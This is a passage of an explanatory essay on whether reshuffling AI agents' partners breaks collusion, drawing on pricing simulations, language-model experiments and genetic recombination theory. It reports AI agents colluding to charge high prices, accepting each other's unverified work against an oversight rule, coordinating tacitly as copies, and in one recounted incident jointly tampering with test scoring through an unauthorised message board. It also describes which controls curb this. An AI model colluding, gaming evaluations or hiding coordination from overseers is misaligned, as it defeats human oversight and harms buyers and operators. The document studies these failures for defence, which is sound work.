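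*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* isolates the effect of a new partner by switching learning off. The researchers trained 1,024 pairs of programs for two million rounds each, froze their tables, then randomly matched programs from different pairs 2,000 times. They measured collusion by price instead of profit, again with 0 for the competitive level and 1 for the monopoly level. With new partners, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell to a similar level, 0.138, when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so differences in those prices do not fully explain the drop.

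This is probably because the two tables work only in combination. Each sets a price for every situation, so together they determine which situation comes next. In 914 of the 1,024 original pairs, all 225 situations led to the same final price or cycle of prices. But as experiments became rarer, a pair visited few situations outside its usual path, so its entries for the others remained poorly trained. A new partner's prices lead into those situations, where nothing guides the two agents back to a high price.

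Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had found the same collapse in a version of the market with 20 prices. Their programs scored between 0.70 and 0.87 on the profit scale in training. When the programs were frozen and matched with programs they had not trained with, their profits fell to the competitive level on average and did not recover, however long they played. Programs that could keep updating returned to fairly high profits, but so slowly that the researchers doubted this would be feasible in a real market.

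Eschenbaum and colleagues also found an exception among programs that could see their own last price but not their rival's. Those that learned to collude did so equally well with rivals they had not trained with. A program that cannot see its rival's prices cannot tailor its responses to them, so it has to rely on simpler patterns that also work with other rivals. They warn that firms could make collusion robust by agreeing on this kind of design in advance, even if each trained its program separately.

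Newcomers can also disturb collusion. In one variation, Calvano and colleagues let a further firm enter and leave the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. This hindered collusion more than any other change they tried, and profits fell below 0.60. The result gives some support to continually adding new agents, but the same outsider kept coming back, and profits remained far above the competitive level.

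### A randomised test of keeping partners

These experiments mostly disturb collusion that has already formed. Arslan and colleagues tested whether rematching can prevent it. They registered their main hypothesis and analysis in September 2026, before the first run, and randomly assigned runs to fixed or changing partners.

Each run had four agents and 16 copies of the market. With fixed partners, agent A faced B in eight markets and C faced D in the other eight for all 8,000 rounds. In the rematched runs, the pairings in all the markets were redrawn at random at the end of every episode, and episodes lasted 50 rounds on average. Each agent combined a small language model with a Q-table, but in effect the table set the price. The team also varied whether agents could see their rival's prices and whether they could exchange messages. The messages made no clear difference, and in one check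 the agents wrote the same sentence whatever was happening in the market.

Averaged over training, agents with fixed partners scored 0.61 on the profit scale and rematched agents scored 0.33. The difference was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35) and was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. Fixed pairs earned about 12% more money. Rematched agents scored slightly below the 0.38 expected from random pricing. There was no gap at round 1,000, but it had reached 0.29 by round 2,000.

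A plain Q-learner without the language model reproduced the effect in all 25 further sets of runs. The effect disappeared with only two agents, because rematching always gave each agent the same partner. This suggests that the effect depends on the partner's identity, and it rules out the interruptions between episodes as the cause.

The effect does not depend on punishment, because it also appeared when agents could not see their rival's prices. In that setting, fixed pairs scored 0.53 and rematched agents 0.23. By the end of training the gap had grown to 0.52, compared with 0.15 (interval −0.13 to 0.46) when prices were visible. In about 80% of the tests on fixed pairs with hidden prices, a price cut would have raised profit immediately and brought no response, but the agents had not discovered this.

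### How much mixing is enough

Further runs with the plain Q-learner varied the probability that the markets would draw new partners at the end of each episode.

| Chance of rematching per episode | Profit level, rival's price visible | Profit level, rival's price hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The whole drop occurs between rematching probabilities of 0 and 0.25. At 0.25, agents get new partners about every 200 rounds, or about 40 times in a run. Rematching four times as often produced no further drop. The runs did not include any probability between 0 and 0.25, so a much lower rate might also be enough.

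Rematching may not be necessary. In one set of runs, a programming mistake gave each agent about three permanent partners in different markets instead of one. Compared with full rematching, one permanent partner raised profits by 0.23 (interval 0.13 to 0.33), and three raised them by only 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17). If threats sustained the high prices, three permanent partners should have raised profits almost as much as one, because each pair would still meet in every round and could punish cheating. The high prices seem to depend instead on each agent learning from a single partner. A platform might therefore get much of the benefit of rematching by giving each agent several stable partners, although five sets of runs are too few to show that this works as well.

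The timing of the mixing also matters. Arslan and colleagues took agents trained with fixed partners, froze them and swapped their partners. Profits fell by 0.33 where prices were visible but by only 0.02 where they were hidden. The hidden-price agents had needed a constant partner to reach high prices, but not to maintain them once trained. They resemble the programs of Eschenbaum and colleagues that saw only their own prices. Rematching such agents during training prevents high prices, but rematching them afterwards has little effect.

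Even the fall of 0.33 does not show that the agents had adapted to one particular partner, since meeting any stranger can cause a fall. When plain Q-learners that could see prices met true strangers from another set of runs, those trained with a fixed partner lost 0.28 and those trained with changing partners lost 0.18, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What happens in the long run

Calvano and colleagues' rematched programs recovered because each pair had time to learn again. If a platform keeps rematching agents, they never have long with one partner, but they might eventually learn a way of colluding that works with all of them. Arslan and colleagues tested this by running the plain Q-learner for a million rounds, with random experiments declining more slowly than in the short runs. The table gives the final profit levels.

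| Length of run | Visible prices, fixed partner | Visible prices, rematched | Hidden prices, fixed partner | Hidden prices, rematched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 rounds | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 rounds | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.09 |

When prices were visible, the rematched agents reached 0.67, and they responded to price cuts with what looked like punishment more often than any other group of plain Q-learners. Rematching delayed collusion here more than it prevented it. When prices were hidden, rematching kept profits near the competitive level throughout.

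The same thing happened when the Q-table from the main experiment ran for a million rounds on its own. The gap between fixed and rematched agents ended at 0.08 with visible prices and 0.59 with hidden ones. Each agent in these runs had only three possible partners, so it met each of them repeatedly. A larger pool might slow this learning further. With eight agents instead of four, the effect of fixed partners was about as strong, but those runs lasted only 8,000 rounds.

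A platform that relies on rematching would therefore do better if it also limited what the agents can see. That may be impractical in an open marketplace, where anyone can look up prices.

### Learning in step, without threats

High prices among learning programs can have two causes. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a distinction between genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments keep prices high, and spurious collusion, in which programs merely fail to find a profitable price cut. The difference should affect how well reshuffling works. Sufficiently patient agents can sustain genuine collusion through threats even if they rarely meet, but patience does not help sustain spurious collusion, which involves no threats.

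Calvano and colleagues favoured punishment as the explanation, partly because a small forced price cut led both programs to lower their prices further before they recovered. A system drifting back to its resting point would not obviously do that. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* confirms that a one-round cut was unprofitable in 92% of its pairs. But programs responded to a forced price rise in much the same way as to a cut, and 77% of them undercut an opponent that would have kept prices high until somebody cheated and then punished forever. The best plan for exploiting a partner would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average. The retaliation therefore discourages the simplest form of cheating but not more profitable ones, which the programs never find.

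Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe how learning alone can keep two programs cooperating. In their example, each player has $2 and either keeps it or puts it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players divide it equally. With g = 1.8, a player receives:

| | Other player invests | Other player keeps |
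|---|---|---|
| Invest | $3.60 | $1.80 |
| Keep | $3.80 | $2.00 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping the money always pays more. The programs hold one estimate for each action and no memory of past rounds, so they cannot retaliate. They nevertheless spend much of their time investing, through a repeated cycle:

1. While both invest, each program's estimate for investing reflects the $3.60 it earns.
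2. Occasional experiments with keeping pay $3.80, so the estimate for keeping rises until one program switches to it.
3. The other now does badly from investing and soon switches too. Both receive $2.00, and their estimates for keeping fall quickly because they use that action in nearly every round.
4. Their estimates for investing hardly change, because they rarely try it. Investing soon looks better to both at about the same time, and they return to it.

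Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. In their mathematical approximation, for programs that start with the same estimates, cooperation can last only if the share of random actions is below

1 − √((2−g)/g).

This is 67% for g = 1.8 but 18% for g = 1.2, so frequent experiments stop the cycle most easily when cooperation adds little. Programs that update their estimates for all actions at the same speed are immune to the cycle.

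Coupling depends on both programs learning from the same rounds, which correlates their estimates. Changing partners should erode this correlation, as recombination erodes linkage disequilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* describes a different outcome for similar programs, in which prices stay fixed at a high level, rather than cycling, once experiments end. These programs do not need to keep learning together to keep prices high.

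Arslan and colleagues tested the coupling explanation. Agents with fixed partners developed tables that resembled their partner's more than other agents' tables, and rematched agents did not. The resemblance was clear with hidden prices and very slight with visible ones. However, plain Q-learners that had never met showed about half of the resemblance found with hidden prices. A learner that updates all its estimates in every round gained nothing from a fixed partner, as coupling predicts, but its profits were expected to fall close to the competitive level and did not. Many of the results also fit another explanation, which is that an agent with several partners may learn the best response to their average behaviour, and this average is more competitive than the behaviour of a single settled partner. Coupling remains a plausible cause, but the experiments have not established it.

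### Language models as sellers

Agents built on language models don't usually set prices from a table. In separate experiments, Arslan and colleagues had copies of a language model choose prices directly, with no training in the market. Each copy read a record of its last 30 rounds and played 500 rounds, either with the same partner throughout or with a partner drawn from the other three each round. The table shows average profits in the last 100 rounds.

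| Model | Rival's price in the prompt | Fixed partner | New partner every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, repeated | No | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | No | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, repeated | Yes | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Yes | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 2 7B | No | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When the rival's price was left out, both Qwen models charged much less if their partners kept changing. These results do not rule out punishment, because demand in this market has no random element and the models could work out the missing price exactly from their own sales. Part of the effect also came from confusing records. When rematched agents saw only their earlier rounds with the current partner, profits rose from 0.04 to 0.25, closing about half of the gap.

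When the prompt included the rival's price, the smaller Qwen model's first result did not replicate. Mistral and OLMo priced high with any partner, so rematching had no pair-specific collusion to break up. All these are small models from 2024, far weaker than the best agents of late 2026, and the team used a single prompt. The Qwen results show that changing partners can matter for language models, but they are weak evidence of how much it would matter for the agents firms use now.

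### What buyers gain

Lower profits for colluders are only useful if buyers benefit. Arslan and colleagues calculated consumer surplus near the end of the 8,000-round runs without messages. This is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid, and it would have been 0.715 at competitive prices. Where agents could not see each other's prices, rematching raised it from 0.54 with fixed partners to 0.63, restoring about half of what buyers had lost. Where prices were visible, rematching raised it only from 0.49 to 0.52. The gains were limited partly because rematched sellers charged more unequal prices, which leaves buyers worse off for the same total profit.

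The simulation does not include any losses from rematching. A real platform would have to weigh these gains, which come from one small simulated market, against whatever its buyers and sellers lose when their trading partners keep changing.

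## Collusion that an agent carries to new partners

Rematching lowered prices among simple pricing programs because much of their collusion depended on which programs were paired. Rematching should be less effective if each agent would behave the same way with any partner. An agent could do so because it remembers what worked before, because misconduct still earns more reward, or because every possible partner is a copy of the same model. Cahyono separated the effects of memory, reward and partner by letting pairs of language-model agents start colluding and then replacing one member.

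### A rule that nobody can satisfy

The task comes from an earlier study by Shi, Zhang and Yang. In each round, two agents each check a piece of code against its specification and record whether it has a bug. They then judge each other's work. The rule lets an agent accept the other's work only on the basis of a complete log of the other's steps. These logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each agent can send only two messages of up to 200 characters. An agent that follows the rule must therefore always reject the other's work.

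However, the reward usually favours accepting work based on a short summary. When a verdict correctly states whether the work was right, both the agent that gave the verdict and the agent that did the work receive 10 points, and accepting usually turns out to be correct. If both agents did their own tasks correctly, one agent's points are as follows.

| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
|---|---|---|
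| Agent accepts | 20 | 10 |
| Agent rejects | 10 | 0 |

An agent gains 10 points by accepting, whatever its partner does, so it can profit from breaking the rule without an accomplice. This makes it more like a single-gene killer than a member of a coalition.

Cahyono counts a round as collusive when both agents accept, and considers collusion formed at the second such round. Cahyono saved each pair's whole history at that point, which gave 45 histories, 15 each from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Cahyono then resumed each history many times with one thing changed, for 1,325 runs in all. Pairs that received no rewards did not collude.

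### Removing the reward or the partner

The table shows how often both agents accepted in the four or five rounds after each change.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each unverified acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
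| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents needed the reward to start colluding but not to continue. Cahyono then replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy of the same model by wiping its memory but keeping its name. With the reward stopped, no newcomer accepted unverified work in any of the 60 runs, so the pairs stopped colluding at once. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini.

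The new partners did have some influence. With their former partners, the GPT-6-Luna agents had accepted 88% of the time and the Gemini agents 100%. With new partners, the rate fell in 12 of the 15 histories for each model. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner made no further difference. They again accepted in 73% of verdicts, and none mentioned the replacement in their stated reasons.

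Replacement eliminated mutual acceptance, but most of the remaining agents' violations persisted, so it would not have been enough for an operator who needs every log checked.

When the reward continued, collusion usually returned. Cahyono also tried newcomers built on a different model and compared each pairing with two fresh agents built on the same models.

| Remaining colluder | Newcomer | Collusion re-formed within five rounds | Same models, both agents fresh |
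|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Gemini | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | Gemini | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | GPT-6-Luna | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Gemini | Gemini | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Gemini | DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Gemini | GPT-6-Luna | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

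With a newcomer of another model, collusion re-formed in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were fresh.

Collusion returned faster when a colluder was paired with a newcomer than when both agents were fresh, mainly because only one of the two still had to learn that accepting benefits it. The colluders did not necessarily teach the newcomers to break the rule. GPT-6-Luna newcomers accepted in 40% of their verdicts beside a colluder and in 31% when both agents were fresh, a difference that could be due to chance. If two agents each accept 31% of the time, independently, both will accept in about 10% of rounds, close to the 12% observed. If a colluder accepts 75% of the time and a newcomer accepts 40% of the time, both will accept in 30% of rounds, close to the 33% observed. Gemini newcomers, however, accepted in 49% of their verdicts beside a Gemini colluder, against 22%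 when both agents were fresh, so colluders may have influenced them directly.

### What the agents remember

Cahyono also removed parts of both agents' memories at the moment when the reward stopped without notice.

| Removed from memory | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Past messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
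| Reasons given for past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No single part of the record carried the collusion in all three models. Among Gemini pairs, the effect of removing past messages also depended on how the collusion had begun. The five pairs that had explicitly agreed to accept each other's work still colluded in 96% of rounds without those messages. In the other ten pairs, one agent had relaxed the rule on its own, and the rate fell to 22%. The explicit agreements had probably left traces elsewhere in the record, for instance in the agents' reasons for their verdicts.

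A small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna histories limited the agents' memory to the most recent rounds. Agents that remembered only the last two rounds stopped colluding immediately, even though one of those rounds had ended in mutual acceptance. Agents that remembered the last five colluded in 24% of the next five rounds and in none of the five after that. With full memories, the rate stayed at 72% throughout. The collusion seems to have depended on agents remembering rounds in which accepting had benefited them, and it declined as they lost those memories.

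Wiping an agent's memory at every reshuffle would make reshuffling more like recombination, but it would not remove the reward for colluding. When both agents' memories were wiped and the reward continued, all 15 DeepSeek pairs were colluding again within five rounds, as were four Gemini pairs and two GPT-6-Luna pairs.

Repairing the rule worked better, and nobody had to identify the colluders first. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now pass between them, then planted faults in one agent's work for three rounds. Colluders that kept their memories accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it.

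That result also suggests that the agents were not loyal to each other. In further tests with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each colluder whether it had received the complete log, and warned that its partner would lose 10 points if it truthfully answered "no". All 60 answers were truthful. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour, colluders accepted the wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. These agents carried to new partners a belief that a summary is good enough. Cahyono considers this a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule, at least while the reward lasts. Agents that deliberately help each other to hide sabotage might respond differently to each of these changes.

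The experiment has other limits. All the main results come from one game and from pairs that began colluding within ten rewarded rounds. Pairs that took longer to start might also stop more easily. The agents kept full transcripts, whereas many real agents keep summaries. In a pilot, five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code. After a replacement, the remaining agent accepted unverified work in half of its verdicts and the newcomer never did, as in the main experiment. But announcing the end of the reward almost stopped the collusion in the pilot, which it had not done in the code task.

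### If everyone changed partners

Cahyono replaced one member of a pair and left the new pair together. No run rotated agents through a larger population, so one can only estimate the effect of doing so. Suppose 20 of 100 agents have acquired the habit of accepting summaries and the reward has ended. Pairing these carriers with each other puts two carriers in 10 of the 50 pairs. Pairing all the agents at random produces an average of 1.9 such pairs and another 16 with one carrier. The table applies the acceptance rates from the experiment to the 20 carriers.

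| Model | Unverified acceptances per round, carriers together | Unverified acceptances per round, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| Gemini | 20.0 | 12.9 |

Random pairing would remove about four-fifths of the pairs in which both agents are carriers, but only 1% to 36% of the unverified acceptances. These figures assume that carriers would treat an unfamiliar carrier as they treated their former partner, and that the rates would stay constant over time.

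Carriers that kept meeting rule-following agents might gradually return to the rule, or the others might pick up the habit. The experiment gives weak evidence that carriers would return to the rule in a population without a reward, since no newcomer adopted the habit and carriers in two of the three models accepted less often. But each newcomer met only one carrier, for at most five rounds. If the reward continues, most agents will probably learn to accept, whoever their partners are. The pricing experiments don't show whether carriers would lose the habit or spread it either, because Arslan and colleagues rematched agents from the start and placed no experienced colluder among them.

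The closest experiment on a whole population is in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026). In its naming game, two agents each choose one of two words and score if the words match. The researchers simulated the choices using probabilities taken from four language models, with one set for each possible memory of the last five interactions, instead of running a model for every choice. They started with 10,000 agents that had settled on one word, made some of them always use the other, and measured how large this committed minority had to be to convert the population in at least half of the runs. The table gives the median across word pairs.

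| Model | Minority needed to overturn the word the population favours: random partners | Four fixed partners | Minority needed to overturn the less favoured word: random partners | Four fixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |

Pairing agents with random partners usually made the population harder to convert, though not with Llama. A small minority has more influence over fixed neighbours, who repeatedly meet the same committed agent. It has the most influence when its members are well connected. On networks where a few agents had many more connections than the rest, the median minority needed to convert the population was 3% if its members held the best-connected positions and 16% if they were placed at random.

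However, mixing also helped a convention spread once it had enough support. In three of the four models, agents with four fixed partners took longer to agree on a word than agents with random partners, in one case 12 times as long. This suggests that reshuffling may contain a collusive habit if few agents have it, but help it spread faster if many do.

The comparison is loose. The naming game rewards agents for matching, so an agent with the minority word does badly with most partners, whereas Cahyono's agents gained from accepting no matter who their partner was. Some of Cahyono's colluders also changed their behaviour, which the committed agents never did. All four models in the naming game are much older than those Cahyono used.

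Whether a habit spreads also depends on what a new partner receives. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents the history of an unfinished task in which another model was about to take a forbidden action, and told them to continue. The agents did harm in 40–95% of these tasks and 0–5% of normal ones. Cahyono's newcomers, who saw only short messages from a colluder, did not pick up the habit unless they learned it from the reward. Reshuffling might therefore spread misconduct if each agent takes over its predecessor's notes or unfinished work. Wu and colleagues tested only one handover at a time, so they did not show a habit passing along a chain of agents.

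### Agents built on the same model

Copies of one model may be able to coordinate without any shared history. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot communicate often make the same choice because one option stands out, which he called a focal point. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions from earlier experiments with people. One question offers Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. If m_j of n players choose option j, the probability that two randomly chosen players match is

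Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The researchers multiplied this by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The table gives averages for 14 questions that people in Amsterdam had answered in the earlier experiments.

| Instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any option | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
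| Guess what another player would pick | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Try to choose the same option as another player | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |

People matched little more often than chance unless they were trying to, but the models often matched even when nobody had asked them to coordinate. Models from the same family gave less varied answers, so they matched more often than models from different families. More reasoning did not improve matching.

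A shared instruction can make models agree almost every time. When the researchers asked models to pick the option most unlike the others, nearly all answers were Ontario, the only option outside the United States. The score was 4.96, so two answers would match about 99% of the time. In other cases, models chose whichever option came first, reasoning that another model would do the same. An operator could remove that cue by showing each agent the options in a different order, but this would not remove a cue like Ontario's location.

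Colluding agents often have to choose the same answer, such as which price to charge or where to leave a message, as players do in a matching game. Matching games are not themselves collusion, because nobody loses when the players agree. If every pair of copies of an agent is equally likely to choose the same answer, reshuffling the copies makes no difference, just as recombination makes no difference to the scattered copies of a transposable element.

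A real incident may have involved coordination of this kind. Passaro and colleagues recount that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and jointly tried to tamper with the scoring of a test they were taking. This led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used an unauthorised message board, and Wu and colleagues point out that nobody has established how they all came to use the same one. They may have had a hidden channel or common inputs, or discovered the board independently. In any case, changing the agents' partners would not have helped while they could all reach the board.

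### Larger groups and mixed models

Agents seem to need more shared history for pricing than for a matching game. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* placed two to five copies of one 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues. It counted prices as settled once they had stayed within 5% of the lowest for 100 rounds. Each group size had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

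| Sellers | Average rounds until prices settled | Average price | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | Not within 1,000 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

For groups of three, four and five sellers, the paper reports smaller excesses than the table does (36%, 11% and 3%) because it compares every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The paper's demand formula gives a lower competitive price as sellers are added, so the table compares each group with the competitive price for its own size. Three sellers charged the full monopoly price, and by the table's measure four overcharged as much as two. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but even their lowest final price averaged 15% above the competitive level. Larger groups of copies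 therefore found it harder to coordinate, but they did not compete fully.

These copies needed around 200 rounds or more to settle, so sharing a model did not give them an agreement from the start. But each group kept the same members throughout, so the experiment does not show whether sellers that had settled would keep their high prices with new partners.

Idowu and colleagues also propose mixing models as a remedy, and its effect depended on how the agents differed. A seller with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion still settled at $1.78, but only after 458 rounds. The larger model tended to hold its price steady and the smaller one followed. Both came from the DeepSeek family, so this is not a strong test of diversity. Language models paired with Q-learners did not settle within 1,000 rounds. The lowest prices at the end averaged $1.51 when the Q-learner had stopped learning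 and $1.58 when it continued.

Differences in the sellers' instructions or information also affected prices. The average price was $1.62 when one seller was told to value future profits and the other to consider only the current round, and $1.58 when only one seller could see the other's past prices.

In a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged $2.31 on average. With an added instruction to avoid collusion, they charged $1.04, barely above their cost of $1. In Cahyono's task, by contrast, agents from three model families kept returning to collusion while the reward favoured it. An operator who can change the agents' instructions or rewards may therefore have a more direct remedy than changing their partners. A marketplace usually cannot make these changes, because the sellers write the instructions and profit from the high prices.

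## Useful partnerships that mixing also breaks up

A crossover can separate a killer allele from its resistant partner, but it can just as easily separate two alleles that help the organism. Randomly reassigning AI agents to teams likewise separates colluders, but it also separates a programmer from the reviewer that knows its usual mistakes. Whether mixing is worth this loss depends partly on how much good work relies on particular partners staying together.

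### Recombination load

Recombination load is the loss of average fitness when recombination breaks up combinations of alleles that selection has favoured. Suppose an organism has one copy of each chromosome, allele A works well with B, and a works well with b. Individuals with a mismatched pair, Ab or aB, have 10% fewer offspring. Among the parents, 40% are AB, 40% are ab, 10% are Ab and 10% are aB, so the linkage disequilibrium is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

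Without recombination, 20% of the offspring are mismatched and average fitness is 0.98. If the loci are unlinked and mating is random, the linkage disequilibrium halves to 0.075, 35% of the offspring are mismatched, and average fitness falls to 0.965, a load of about 1.5%. At r = 0.01, the load is only 0.03%. Tight linkage therefore protects a helpful pair just as it protects a killer and its partner.

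Fruit flies provide a test because males have no crossing over, so a chromosome from a male has been through one fewer generation of recombination than a chromosome from a female. *Recombination load associated with selection for increased recombination* (Charlesworth and Barton, 1996) describes a 1974 experiment in which flies with two copies of a male-derived chromosome survived better than flies with two copies of a female-derived one. Flies with two different male-derived chromosomes also did better than flies with two different female-derived ones. But these differences were very small, and flies with one male-derived and one female-derived chromosome did best, which recombination load does not explain.

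In Charlesworth and Barton's models of harmful mutations, the load was usually around 0.01% or less, but it reached 0.7% when selection killed every individual with more than a certain number of mutations. Selection does not necessarily oppose recombination when there is a load, because recombination can lower average fitness while producing more very good and very bad combinations, which gives selection more variation to act on.

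Becks and Agrawal (2012), in *The Evolution of Sex Is Favoured During Adaptation to New Environments*, observed this in rotifers, tiny animals that can reproduce with or without sex. Ten populations stayed in the conditions they had adapted to, and ten moved to conditions with different food and salinity. In the populations that stayed, sexually produced offspring were much less fit than asexually produced ones. In the populations that moved, sexually produced offspring were fitter for two to four weeks, and the rotifers evolved a greater tendency to reproduce sexually. Both trends reversed once the populations had adapted.

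The researchers also induced random samples of rotifers to reproduce sexually or asexually. Roze (2012), in *Disentangling the Benefits of Sex*, points out that the sexual offspring had lower average fitness in every treatment, but more variable fitness. Sex was breaking up good combinations of genes even while selection favoured it. The benefit came from the few exceptionally fit offspring, whose descendants inherited the tendency to reproduce sexually. Roze cautions that the increase in sex was modest and temporary, and that biologists do not know how often natural populations adapt this quickly.

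### Rowers and good mixers

Mixing can also reward alleles that do well in many combinations. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins compares genes to rowers competing for places in a boat. Each day, a coach draws crews at random and races them. A good rower sometimes loses because of weak crewmates, but over many races the best rowers win more often than the others. The coach can therefore identify them without keeping any crew together.

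Rowers also need to suit each other, and LitCharts' study guide to *The Selfish Gene* notes that it helps if they speak the same language. If crews that mix English and German speakers row badly, random draws favour whichever language is more common among the candidates, because its speakers more often end up in a crew that understands them. A useful partnership can survive mixing if suitable partners are common, but so can a collusive habit that most agents already share.

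Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008) turned this idea into a theory of sex. They argued that selection in a sexual population favours mixability, the ability of an allele to perform well across different combinations, and that breaking up good combinations is essential to this process. One measure of an allele's mixability is the average fitness of all the genotypes that contain it, with each genotype counted equally. *Why Sex?* (Simons Foundation, 2010) gives an example with three alleles at each of two loci. The numbers are the fitness of each combination.

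| | With B1 | With B2 | With B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| A2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| A3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Without sex, A1B1 and A2B2 take over. With sex, A1 and A2 each have an average fitness of 4 across their possible partners, while A3 averages 4.67. A3 and B3 should therefore spread, leaving the population with a fitness of 6 instead of 7.

Whether they do depends on how strong selection is, because a helpful pair can withstand even free recombination if its advantage is large enough. Suppose the loci are unlinked, all nine combinations start equally common, and each point in the table adds 1% to a baseline number of offspring. A3 and B3 then take over. But if the points are themselves the relative numbers of offspring, A1B1 leaves seven times as many as A1B2, and selection rebuilds the good pairs faster than recombination separates them. A3 rises from 33% to 37% in two generations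 and then declines, and eventually A1B1 or A2B2 takes over, whichever has a slight lead.

A population contains only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of alleles. In *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020) simulated 2,000 individuals with 16 loci and two alleles at each, giving 65,536 possible combinations. They compared two alleles at one locus, one of which was 1.1% better on average across all the combinations. After one generation, the better allele had gained more in 58% of trials, although only 4.3% of the combinations had appeared. When the difference was 8% or more and they removed chance differences in reproduction, the better allele gained more in at least 98% of trials. Random mixing made the combinations that appeared representative of the rest.

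Livnat acknowledged that the theory does not explain why sex survives in the short term despite its disadvantages. The biologist Sean Rice told the Simons Foundation that sex may help populations evolve simply by producing new combinations quickly, and that this effect could be hard to separate from mixability.

A later version of the theory has also drawn criticism. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012) treats each locus as a player in a game and the alleles as its possible moves. All players receive the same payoff, the organism's fitness, and each shifts towards the moves that have done best. In 2014, Chastain and colleagues argued from this model that sexual populations maximise a combination of accumulated fitness and genetic diversity. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, showed that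 the link to learning holds more generally than Chastain and colleagues had proved. But they also showed that alleles at different loci can become strongly associated, contrary to an assumption of the 2014 argument. Any population that settles down maximises the combination of fitness and diversity, wherever it settles, so doing so is not a special advantage of sex.

Mixing favours alleles that do not depend on particular partners, whether or not they help the organism. In the models of mixability, an allele can do well only by making the organism fitter, but where drive is possible, it can also do well by biasing its own transmission. Recombination holds back a killer allele that needs a separate resistant partner, because it splits the two up. A *wtf* gene carries its own antidote, so it does well beside almost any other allele.

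### Dropout and varied partners

Vasylenko and colleagues write that mixability theory helped to motivate dropout, which contributed to the sudden progress of deep learning in 2012. Dropout is a method of training neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. It switches off units at random during training, often half at a time, so that no unit can depend on particular others being present.

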